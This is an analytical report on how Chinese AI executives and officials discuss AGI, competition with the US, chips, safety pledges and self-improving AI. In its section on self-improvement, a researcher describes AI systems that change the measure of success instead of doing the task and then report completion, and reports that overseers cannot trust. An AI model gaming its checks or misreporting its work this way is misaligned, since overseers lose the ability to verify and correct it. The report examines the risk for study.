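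Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, explicitly contrasted China's approach with that of the United States when he met winners of an international student programming contest at Huawei's Shanghai campus on 14 November 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, he told them that the Americans pursue AGI and superintelligence to answer questions about what a human is and where society is going, while China concentrates on solving practical problems. Deng, in *Huawei’s founder makes subtle dig at lofty pursuits in AI*, interprets this as a quiet criticism of the American approach and links it to Huawei's investments.

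The minutes of the meeting, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), suggest a less dismissive attitude. Ren called himself an amateur in AI and divided its questions by time frame. He left the years from 2045 to 3045 to sociologists and anthropologists and the next 10 to 20 years to leading scientists, and said Huawei looks only three to five years ahead. He thinks universities should explore humanity's future while companies create business value, and that mixing up these goals could set both back.

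His examples were very small improvements in large industries. He said AI makes blast furnaces 1% more efficient and coal sorting 0.1% more precise. He also mentioned mines and ports that run without workers on site, and a Shanghai hospital that uses a model to help diagnose cancer. All of these would fit easily into the AI+ plan. But his remark about China described Huawei better than the country as a whole, since Wu had predicted superintelligence on stage in Hangzhou seven weeks earlier.

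### How the two languages fit together

Wu's speeches contain four ways of connecting AGI with application. Other executives and some officials use parts of them too.

"The goal of AGI is to free humans from 80% of routine work", Wu said on 24 September 2025. He gave no source for the 80%. His statement presents AGI as a way to save labour rather than as a scientific milestone, which matches what the AI+ plan expects from AI in general. The argument is awkward for officials because many people earn their living from routine work. Wu addressed this only by noting that earlier revolutions in productivity had created new kinds of demand.

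**AGI as infrastructure.** In the same speech Wu declared that "tokens are the electricity of the future". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and cloud companies charge customers by the number they use. The comparison implies that people can support building data centres without believing in AGI, just as people in 1900 could support building power stations without foreseeing the refrigerator. Wu returned to this history in 2026, saying that the world's annual electricity output around 1900 would last only two hours today, according to the DoNews article. Of the four arguments, this one changed least between his 2025 and 2026 keynotes, probably because it is also Alibaba's business plan.

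**AGI through robots and factories.** Wu argued on 24 September 2025 that "AI must directly access more comprehensive, raw data from the physical world". On this view, superintelligence requires using AI in cars, machines and robots, because they supply experience that text can't. A government that puts AI into every factory would therefore be helping to build superintelligence, whether or not it meant to. This is the most ambitious of the four connections, and it resembles Jamestown's claim that the state expects wide use and frontier research to support each other. But Wu's argument can't show that the AI+ plan was written with superintelligence in mind.

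Local officials similarly connect AGI with science. In July 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Government's website reported on a conference session under the headline *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). A month later, the AI+ plan put science first among its fields.

**AGI as a distant aim behind present products.** On 7 November 2025, Wu told his audience in Wuzhen that superintelligence "remains far in the future", and most of what he described was already available. Li and Ren also described the largest questions as distant, but they did so to explain why companies should concentrate on something else. Wu could keep superintelligence in his speech because it was too distant to worry anyone.

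All four quotations come from the head of a company that sells models, chips and cloud services, so they can't show how common these arguments are. A start-up with few customers and no data centres would find the comparison to electricity harder to make. The quotations show that an executive can promise superintelligence in public and still give officials several practical reasons to like the idea.

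### Does the AI+ plan narrow what executives say about AGI?

The executives' statements offer little evidence that the State Council's August 2025 plan, which left out AGI, made them more careful about discussing it. Wu had already spoken of an AGI transformation in 2024, and a month after the plan was released he also spoke of superintelligence. Li had stressed applications long before the plan, and Haier and Aveva had no reason to discuss AGI.

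The 2026 keynote also fits poorly with the idea that Wu's vocabulary follows official texts. By then the Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI had given him better official support for the term than ever, yet reports of his keynote were about thinking as a commodity. Alibaba's finances are a likelier explanation, since investors who see spending grow faster than revenue will want to hear what the company can sell. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital spending rose 75% to about 67.7 billion yuan, while revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 45% to about 48.4 billion, according to 北京商报.

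Xi's call in July for AI to remain under human control probably didn't lead Wu to talk less about machines surpassing people, since his company advertised a model that improved itself for a month without human participation. Wu did end the 2026 speech by saying that more powerful AI makes people more powerful, which fits Xi's call.

The plan did restrain Wu's tone on AGI at the official event in Wuzhen, where he mentioned the State Council's goals early in his speech and put superintelligence far in the future. His own goal stayed the same, and the plan gave him a respectable reason to pursue it, because a country that wants agents everywhere by 2030 will need a great deal of computing power.

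On this evidence, the AI+ plan mainly gives companies a justification for what they already wanted to build and sell, partly because of how the plan is written. Afra quotes Sheehan's observation that the plan is about using roughly today's AI to meet the Party's economic, social and political goals. Its targets cover only use, so an executive who promises to help meet them can say almost anything about how capable AI should become.

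## How does self-reliance affect talk of competition with the United States?

Chinese officials say that China must master its own AI technology, above all chips, and that AI should not be a contest that one country wins at the expense of the others. Chinese executives who talk about the United States have to stay consistent with both messages. They can do this by saying that their company does original work, is catching up through its own efforts and shares the results with the world, but a promise to dominate the Americans would contradict the second message.

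### The official line on rivalry

In Xinhua's summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi wanted China to "face disparities head-on" and win superiority in AI, but he also called AI an international public good that can enrich all of humanity. "Superiority" is CSET's translation of 优势. The Jamestown Foundation translates it as "advantage", which sounds less like a plan to dominate others.

Jamestown nevertheless reads an ambition for AGI into similar language in Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to DigiChina's collection on the 2025 session, thinks China expects to win by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to AGI. The summary fits her reading better, because the strengths Xi listed were China's data, industries, many uses for AI and large market.

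People with official careers discuss the rivalry openly in Party publications. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wrote in the *People's Daily* on 11 March 2026 that developing AI is a competition between companies and, even more, between countries. His article appears in Chinese and English in Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Two months later Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy for information technology, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI was imperative for "winning strategic initiative".

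Diplomats use very different language. At a briefing on 5 June, the spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not belong to major countries, "still less dominated by contest and rivalry" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI should be a symphony, not "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In August, when Washington was pressing other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI, the foreign ministry urged everyone to abandon zero-sum thinking (Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)*, 2026).

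The *People's Daily* printed messages of both competition and cooperation within three months, which suggests that officials do not simply reserve the first for audiences at home and the second for audiences abroad. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026). In June, the newspaper ran a commentary saying the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, 2026). The commentary accepted that competition and cooperation could coexist, and objected to American limits on chips, investment and cloud computing.

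Chinese officials object to a country using its lead to shut others out, which they accuse the United States of doing, but not to competition itself. A Chinese executive can therefore safely say that the company wants to catch up or that American controls are unfair, but it would be much more awkward to say that China should use AI to gain the kind of dominance its diplomats condemn.

### From imitation to original work

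DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was speaking in roughly this way before most of these texts existed. In his first public interview, published on 23 May 2023, he said DeepSeek was going to build AGI and would do research as well as replicate GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He said copying was cheap because a company could work from public papers and code, while research needed many more experiments and better people. He gave curiosity as the reason for paying the extra cost. He also planned to publish most of DeepSeek's training results so that even makers of small apps could use large models and a few companies would not monopolise them. In the translation accompanying Yu (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he does not present any of this as a contest between China and the United States.

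Liang's second interview, from July 2024, is much more about the nation. He said that China "should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding", because its companies had spent thirty years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from applications. He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cite, and that China would always remain a follower unless this changed. The full translation is in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

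He also estimated that China's best models needed about twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. By his estimate, they therefore needed about four times the computing power for the same result. DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps through research.

This is only partly self-reliance. Liang pointed out that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from abroad, and said China could train its own top researchers. But he also credited generations of "Western-led tech communities" with the progress that Chinese companies had taken for granted, and said Nvidia's lead was the work of a whole Western industry, not just one company. He thought Chinese chipmakers struggled partly because they had only second-hand information. He wanted Chinese engineers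 to join that international community as equals, whereas the official goal of self-reliance is to stop depending on it.

He also did not sound self-reliant about chips. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which implies that he would have bought American chips if he could.

The April 2025 session and the AI+ plan both came later, so they can't have shaped either interview. But self-reliance was already an established policy. MERICS dates one early example to March 2020, when Huawei released its own AI software framework to reduce China's reliance on those from Google and Meta. Liang's appeal for original work suited that policy, but he may have made it because he ran a research laboratory.

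### Ren Zhengfei on chips

On 10 June 2025 the *People's Daily* ran a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. A month earlier, American officials had warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules. Asked about the warning, Ren said the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind.

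Ren then explained why this didn't matter much. Huawei makes up for weaker chips with better mathematics and by linking many of them into clusters, which he said could match state-of-the-art computing results. He added that China had plenty of electricity and excellent communications networks, and that nobody could cut off its software, because software is only mathematics and code. Schneider (2025), annotating the translation in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, notices the tension between this confidence and Ren's admission a few answers earlier.

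Admitting that Chinese chips lag and expressing confidence that China can overcome this both support the case for self-reliance. Huawei would need less public support if Chinese chips already matched American ones, and that support would be wasted if the chips were hopeless. Ren described China as behind but able to remedy that domestically. He said Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan a year on research and development, including 60 billion for basic research without performance targets, and that China would never catch up with the United States without such work. Miao made nearly the same argument about clusters in the *People's Daily* nine months later, conceding that individual chips fell short and praising the engineering that compensates for it.

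The state-run newspaper *China Daily* repeated the admission in English the next day, in *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025).

### Open models and the "China team"

Releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and run them, lets a company satisfy both official messages. Miao says open source is how China has caught up in AI models, because it draws on talent at home and abroad, and contrasts it with the closed models of large American companies. In his July speech, Xi listed open source first among the things countries should encourage and described China as a provider of AI public goods. Chinese reporters use similar language. At a foreign ministry briefing in March 2026, a reporter from The Paper praised two companies' models, including MiniMax's, and asked about China's "contribution to the world" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry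 Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026*).

Developers give more ordinary reasons for releasing their models openly. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that it earned respect, and that staying closed would protect a lead only briefly. In January 2026 Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, recalled that his team first released a very small model because a junior colleague wanted students with little computing power to finish their degrees on time. Later, Korean acquaintances told him that Qwen understood no Korean, and users in Pakistan asked for Urdu. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects. Lin said that anyone whose goal was not to help all of humanity might do better not to build such models, though he also mentioned Alibaba Cloud's wide range of customers. MERICS gives a commercial explanation for the industry as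 a whole, saying that open models help Chinese companies win over developers worldwide.

The press often presents companies' AI work in national terms. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model so close to Xi's July 2026 speech that DigiChina calls the release "seemingly coordinated". On 13 August the *Global Times* described K3 as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and as "one member of the 'China team'" in AI. The article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), uses K3 to introduce a passage on the Party's leadership of AI. That January, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had spoken of AGI in terms of humanity as a whole. Quoting a conversation with his own chatbot, he said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

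The same article quotes Zhang Jianzhong, the founder of the chip company Moore Threads, who combines both messages. He said China should base its development on "independence and controllability" while keeping computing power inclusive and accessible. Moore Threads sells Chinese chips, so Zhang's use of the official phrase also promotes his company's products.

A *China Daily* essay from the same week, which Tsinghua CISS republished as *Beyond the AI race* (2026), says K3 has strengthened the impression that China is no longer merely catching up but is one of the world's leading AI powers. It then says the next chapter should not be about rivalry.

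This way of talking depends on companies continuing to release their best models openly. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, one of DigiChina's contributors, says they might stop because rising training costs make paid, closed models more attractive and because more capable open models are more dangerous to release. She also sees a competitive purpose in open release, since the popularity of Chinese models gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Another contributor, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some open models. If it does, executives will find it harder to present their models as a gift to the world.

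### A 20% chance of leading

Executives and researchers can also be much gloomier than the press. At AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, the panel's moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. When he pressed Lin for a number, Lin said 20% and called even that very optimistic.

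The figure comes from ChinaTalk's translated transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same one. A CNN analysis by Liu, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes Lin as saying "below 20 percent". In ChinaTalk's version, Lin begins his answer by calling the question "dangerous", which might suggest political danger, but in Geopolitechs' version he calls it only "tough". Lin explains, in ChinaTalk's version, that people aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything at such an event, which sounds more like embarrassment than fear.

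His main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China, and that American laboratories used a huge share of theirs for research on next-generation models. At Alibaba, serving existing customers used up most of the team's computing power. Spending figures broadly support this. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's three-year programme, worth over $53 billion, with the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026.

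Zhipu's Tang Jie was almost as blunt at the same event. He said the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. Some people thought China's open models had overtaken America's, but he said the best American models are mostly closed and so don't appear in comparisons of open ones. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was more hopeful. He called the chance of a Chinese leader in AI quite high, but said it depended partly on whether China could build its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

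Official writers were more confident than any of the three. In his *Qiushi* article that May, Yu Xiaohui wrote that leading Chinese teams often catch up with or overtake key technologies within one or two rounds of model development, each of which now takes weeks. If pressure from above were making company staff exaggerate China's strength, the engineers should have sounded more like him.

### Why frankness about weakness is acceptable

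Mainland media openly reported the pessimism at the conference. Two days after the event, Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that the speakers had warned about the technological gap with the United States.

Executives could acknowledge that Chinese chips were behind partly because Xi himself had conceded weak points in key technologies.

The speakers also differed in what they blamed. Liang blamed American export bans. Lin and Yao also blamed habits at home, such as wealthy investors preferring safe bets and researchers avoiding unsolved problems, but they didn't blame censorship, regulators or the Party in either transcript. Tang came closest to addressing the government when he said it might be able to help give talented people more time for real innovation, but he put this as a request and said conditions were already improving. Jack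 Ma had attacked the regulators in 2020, but none of these speakers did.

Schneider suggests another reason: Beijing and Huawei both gain if Washington underestimates them. American officials might relax export controls if they believed Chinese chipmakers were too weak for the change to matter much. This is plausible for Ren, who was answering a question about an American warning. But in the same interview he said that Huawei's clusters match the state of the art, which would be odd if he wanted to look weak. The explanation works less well for Lin, who gave his estimate reluctantly to a Chinese audience.

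Frank remarks often support the case for self-reliance. Lin told the panel that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers had asked him what kind of model to expect in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip. He couldn't tell them, and he regretted not pushing them harder, because the same basic type of model was still in use. He hoped Chinese companies might now design models and chips together. A planner could use that story to argue for more investment in Chinese chips.

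But the same complaints can support a different policy. If computing power is the main obstacle, the quickest remedy is to buy more American chips, which would take customers away from Huawei and Moore Threads. Domestic chips also wouldn't address the caution that Lin and Yao described. Speakers can leave these conclusions unsaid, which lets officials take the complaints as an argument for self-reliance, which they already believe in.

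### The claim that AGI would decide the contest

Chinese executives rarely say that AGI would give China a decisive advantage over the United States, though the equivalent claim about the United States is common in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT appeared, American policy circles took up the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance.

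According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, though Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu are exceptions. But neither presented AGI as a national weapon. Liang treats it as a scientific problem in his interviews, and Wu treated AI as something to sell in his 2025 keynote.

Official policy gives executives a reason to avoid saying they hope for lasting Chinese dominance. Chinese officials associate such dominance with the United States. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's 2025 collection, thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States wanted to reach AGI first to gain and use a decisive advantage over China. In July 2026 the commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony", as Xinhua reported in *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). An executive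 who expressed hope for Chinese dominance would be confirming what Americans say about China, just when diplomats were denying it. Executives also have little to gain from saying this, since the AI+ plan's targets all concern the use of AI.

Fear of sanctions gives companies a separate reason to avoid talk of competition with the United States. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly out of concern about Chinese military power. In 2026 it also began threatening AI companies over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a memorandum that Fudan University researchers discuss, the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models this way, and by July senior officials were calling for investigations and possible sanctions. Those officials could quote a founder who promised that AGI would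 let China dominate the United States. Executives do think about such risks. Schneider cites a report in The Information that managers at ByteDance and Tencent worried that even using Huawei's chips would attract American scrutiny.

Companies also have foreign customers to lose. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that text models and assistants earn little in China and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. A bank in Singapore or a ministry in Brazil may use a cheap Chinese model, but probably not if its maker talks about Chinese supremacy.

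The timing slightly favours fear of sanctions over diplomacy as the explanation. Liang's first interview came seven months after the American chip controls and five months before Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, and he was already talking about sharing AI rather than national victory. But a single interview with a man who says he is driven by curiosity is weak evidence. Huawei's case is evidence against the sanctions explanation. The company already faces heavy American restrictions, so it has less to fear from new ones, but Ren was still modest about its strength. His business doesn't depend on AGI, however, so he had little reason to make claims about it.

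The strongest evidence that policy shapes what executives say is that official writers also avoid describing AGI as a competition between countries. Miao and Yu Xiaohui write freely about international competition, and they have no customers to lose to American sanctions. Yet Miao discusses AGI only as something nobody has achieved, in a passage arguing that open development is better, and Yu places the "commanding heights" in industrial applications. If only the fear of sanctions explained the companies' caution, these writers should have been bolder about AGI than the companies. Some of the writers' caution may still be meant to protect Chinese companies, since American officials read *Qiushi*.

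Executives may also doubt that AGI will settle the contest with the United States, or see that saying so doesn't help them. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". A country that gets such a tool a year late has not necessarily lost for good. Chan points out that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI. If a Chinese founder who shares Lin's estimate tells investors that AGI will settle the contest, the implication is that China will probably lose.

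Companies that sell abroad, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, probably avoid talk of competing with the United States more because of the risk of sanctions and lost customers, which would hurt them directly, than because of policy. Policy better explains what executives say instead, since officials welcome talk of "contribution", openness and catching up. Public statements are little help in separating the two reasons further, because executives know that foreigners translate any important Chinese interview within days. Remarks that a speaker didn't expect to become public, such as those by Liang that leaked in 2026, are a better test of whether executives avoid the subject only in public.

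## What do executives say about catastrophic risk and slowing down?

Chinese AI companies have promised in writing to manage severe risks, but their leaders say little in public about catastrophe. The dangers they name are mostly lost jobs, concentrated ownership and, more recently, weaker human supervision of AI that helps build its successors. *Qiushi* warned of human extinction on 16 November 2026, but no head of a major Chinese AI company seems to have done so, or to have answered the September call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for leading laboratories to slow down.

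### What the companies have signed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company promised to assess severe risks before and during training as well as before release, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

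The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared published safety policies in 2025 and found that twelve companies had one, but Zhipu did not.

The AI Industry Alliance of China published safety commitments in December 2024. The alliance has its secretariat at the state research academy that Yu Xiaohui heads. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release (partly by having staff attack them), protect data and infrastructure, explain what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote a month later that Chinese companies' promises were converging with those of Western companies.

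The two texts overlap a good deal on testing and transparency, but the Chinese signatories did not agree to set thresholds or to give up a model that exceeds them. A company could therefore find something alarming in its tests and still release the model without breaking any of its promises to the alliance.

"Safe and controllable" commits a company to less than either text. It describes a quality that AI should have, but not who checks for it or what happens when it is missing. An outsider could in principle discover that Zhipu had released a model that exceeds the company's own threshold, or that a member of the alliance has no safety team, but there is no comparable way to show that a company has fallen short of "safe and controllable". The phrase also covers political content, so a company can apply it to a chatbot that reliably avoids forbidden subjects, which has nothing to do with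 the severe risks discussed in Seoul.

Zhipu agreed to a conditional stop in the Seoul pledge, more than two years before Amodei's essay, so not all Chinese companies reject talk of stopping. But its promise covers one company and one dangerous model, while Amodei asked the whole leading group to improve its models more slowly.

### A warning about jobs in Wuzhen

On 7 November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave the bleakest forecast to come from inside a Chinese AI company. He was on stage with the heads of several other technology companies at the government-backed conference in Wuzhen, where Alibaba's Eddie Wu spoke about superintelligence the same day. DeepSeek had made few public appearances since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended Xi's symposium that February.

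Chen said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its possible effects on society, according to Reuters. He thought models might become good enough to take some people's jobs in the next five to ten years. In ten to twenty years, they might take over the rest of human work, and society would face a huge challenge. Technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender".

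Officials are sensitive about unemployment, and in 2023 Weibo blocked a well-known business writer partly for hyping it. Chen still raised the subject at an official event, and no punishment has been reported. He made the warning easier to accept by placing the worst of it a decade or more away. He also assigned responsibility to companies and didn't criticise the government.

Chen's forecast is very different from *Qiushi*'s warning a year later. In his forecast, AI does what people want so well that employers no longer need workers. He spoke as a researcher, so the remark is only indirect evidence of what Liang thinks.

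### The founders of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu

Moonshot's Yang Zhilin came closer to the subject on 10 January 2026, when he spoke to researchers at the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. He had asked the company's chatbot, Kimi, whether it would keep developing AGI even though the technology might threaten humanity. He quoted its reply, an argument for continuing that referred to the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang therefore raised a threat to humanity in public ten months before the *Qiushi* article, though only as a question, which he answered with the chatbot's reply.

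MiniMax's Yan Junjie has worried more about who will own AGI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, before officials and much of the industry, he said that AGI would arrive, that it should serve ordinary people, and that no single organisation should own it. This position fits the official description of AI as a public good, and it also suits MiniMax, a start-up that larger rivals could otherwise drive out of the market.

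Zhipu's Tang Jie has said the most. On 11 July 2026 he sent staff a letter titled "The great wave has come", which soon reached the press. *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (周鑫雨, 2026) identifies three bets in the letter: AI that can carry out long tasks, fully autonomous systems of agents, and AI that improves itself. A day later, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported Tang's view that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers.

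Tang's claim is plausible for ordinary software flaws, because outside researchers can inspect an open model. It is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards. Zhipu also has a business interest in openness, since free models help it attract developers abroad.

Popa points out that when Tang spoke, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Tang was publicly defending a practice that officials might soon restrict. His remark is slight evidence against the idea that founders talk about safety only in words the state has already approved.

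### Self-improvement as an engineering plan

In 2026, Chinese developers began to speak openly about recursive self-improvement. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, and she saw a practical path to it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that major policymakers and investors filled the room.

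At its results briefing on 31 August, Zhipu said it was aiming for self-evolution with GLM-6.0, its next main model. Its chairman, Liu Debing, described stages running from chatting and coding through agents and shared work to "Autonomous AI", whose Chinese name means self-evolving AI. *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (可杨, 2026) reports that Zhipu places itself between coding and the next two stages, so it is still some way from the last one.

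The most precise statement is in a document for investors. On 12 September Zhipu announced that it would raise about HK$39.3 billion from new shares and convertible bonds. The filing defines a term, "fully self-training", that 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes as the company's technical name for recursive self-improvement. The next GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built. The loop has three parts:

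- Models produce their own training data by playing against themselves. Rules, test runs, other models and human spot checks then filter the results.
- Agents collect real tasks and turn them into training exercises. They attempt each task, write the program that checks the answer, and confirm that a solution exists.
- Models help improve the software that trains and runs them.

About HK$23.5 billion, or 60% of the money, pays for recursive self-improvement, the rest of the next model, and computing power to train the model and serve customers. The filing doesn't give a separate sum for recursive self-improvement, though Chinese technology media reported that the 60% would go to it.

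Five days later Tang published an example of the third part. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work to get a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, running on Chinese chips. The system's throughput roughly tripled in two weeks. Zhipu now runs the service on more than 100,000 such chips. Tang also claimed, Yicai reports, that every task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successor.

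Tang explained that agents usually got stuck because they didn't know why something had become worse, not because they couldn't write code. An agent that learns throughput has fallen by 20% still doesn't know which layer of the system is at fault or what to test next. His team therefore gave the agents quick, lightweight checks on small parts of the system. Using these checks, one agent found a fault in how data moved between chips and cut the time lost there from over 30% to under 1%.

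凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) quotes Tang Jie as saying that Zhipu is still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" already exists. He says engineers no longer solve most problems themselves, but people still set the goals, design the feedback from which agents learn, and review every high-risk change.

Tang's post describes what human control involves, much more specifically than the phrase "safe and controllable" does. It came two months after Xi had asked for AI to remain always under human control, but Tang may simply have been describing sensible engineering. A high-risk change could just mean one that might crash a widely used service. Nothing in the post suggests that he was thinking about an AI with goals of its own.

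Ma Xingjun, a young researcher at Fudan University who works on safe self-improvement, described how such a loop could fail in an interview with 张静 (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*. He said that AI sometimes changes the measure of success instead of doing the task, then reports that it has finished, and that only a later check reveals this. He also said that when the code and reports become too long for people to review, they have to ask the AI, whose answers they may not be able to trust. Zhipu's plan would have agents write the programs that check their own work, which makes the human spot checks very important. 量子位's account of the filing doesn't give the number of spot checks or any result that would make the company stop.

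By November, Tang was discussing the danger more directly. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported on 2 November that Tang considers recursive self-improvement both a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. This is the clearest statement from the founder of a Chinese AI company that the technology it is building could become harder for people to supervise. It came two weeks before *Qiushi* wrote about an intelligence explosion, so it can't have been a response to that article.

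Yao Shunyu, who became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, described self-improvement as "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. This is only one phrase, but its tone is far from that of *Qiushi*, which warns that self-improving AI might escape human constraints. Zhipu's and Tencent's scientists treat it as the next thing to build.

American companies are building the same thing, but some say when they would hold back. 张静 reports that OpenAI said on 22 September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely. Zhipu's plan for its next model has no such condition, although its Seoul pledge seems to require one.

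### Who answered Amodei?

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's essay almost at once. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry replied within two days. State media quoted critics from outside the companies, including Xiang Ligang, an independent telecoms industry observer, who called Amodei's language about China "hostile" and "groundless" in the *Global Times*.

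Amodei's essay was easy for Chinese readers to take offence at. He wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes in full. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. A Chinese founder who endorsed the essay would have been endorsing a plan to put Chinese companies further behind.

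Four days later, a longer Global Times article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), accused the Americans of trying to protect their market dominance. Chinese technology analysts interviewed for the article pointed out that the Americans' companies were still speeding up work on computing power, new models and plans to sell shares.

Zhipu announced its fundraising on the day Amodei's essay appeared, but a company can't prepare a share sale of that size in a day, so the timing isn't evidence that Zhipu was responding to the essay. Tang published his post on self-improvement five days later. He may have known about the essay at the time, though neither press account of the post reports him mentioning Amodei.

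Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, compared fourteen essays and statements on AI's future, most of them American, and concluded that Chinese leaders were not writing anything similar. In his table, nearly everyone from an American laboratory names loss of control as the main risk and expects very powerful AI within a decade, while the four Chinese entries give no timing. Parekh is a commentator who thinks that rules should follow use, and he chose the entries himself. Still, no essay by a Chinese founder has turned up that contradicts him.

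The fullest Chinese rejection of a slowdown came from two scientists, Gao Wen and Gong Ke, who spoke on 2 December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy. Gong heads an institute that studies AI development strategy. Kanchwala's headline, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, could give the impression that company heads had spoken. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) more accurately calls Gao and Gong advisers.

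Gao said that "development is paramount" and argued that regulators should not hold AI back over any single worry. He thought restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with new designs, and wanted companies to be required to report accidents.

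Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, raised the most serious difficulty for Gao's approach. According to Kanchwala, he warned that developers might not be able to tell in advance that a new model was about to exceed its limits. A rule aimed only at dangerous systems might then take effect after the danger had appeared. Gong's comparison to aviation has a similar weakness, because engineers learned a great deal from crashes, none of which threatened everyone at once.

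Gao's exception probably wouldn't cover Zhipu's loop, because people still set the goals, but it would cover a later system that chose its own. So even the scientists who rejected a slowdown accept restrictions on the kind of AI that worries Amodei most, and Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit specifically for recursive self-improvement. The two sides disagree more about who should slow down and when than about whether a limit could ever be justified.

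### Before and after the *Qiushi* article

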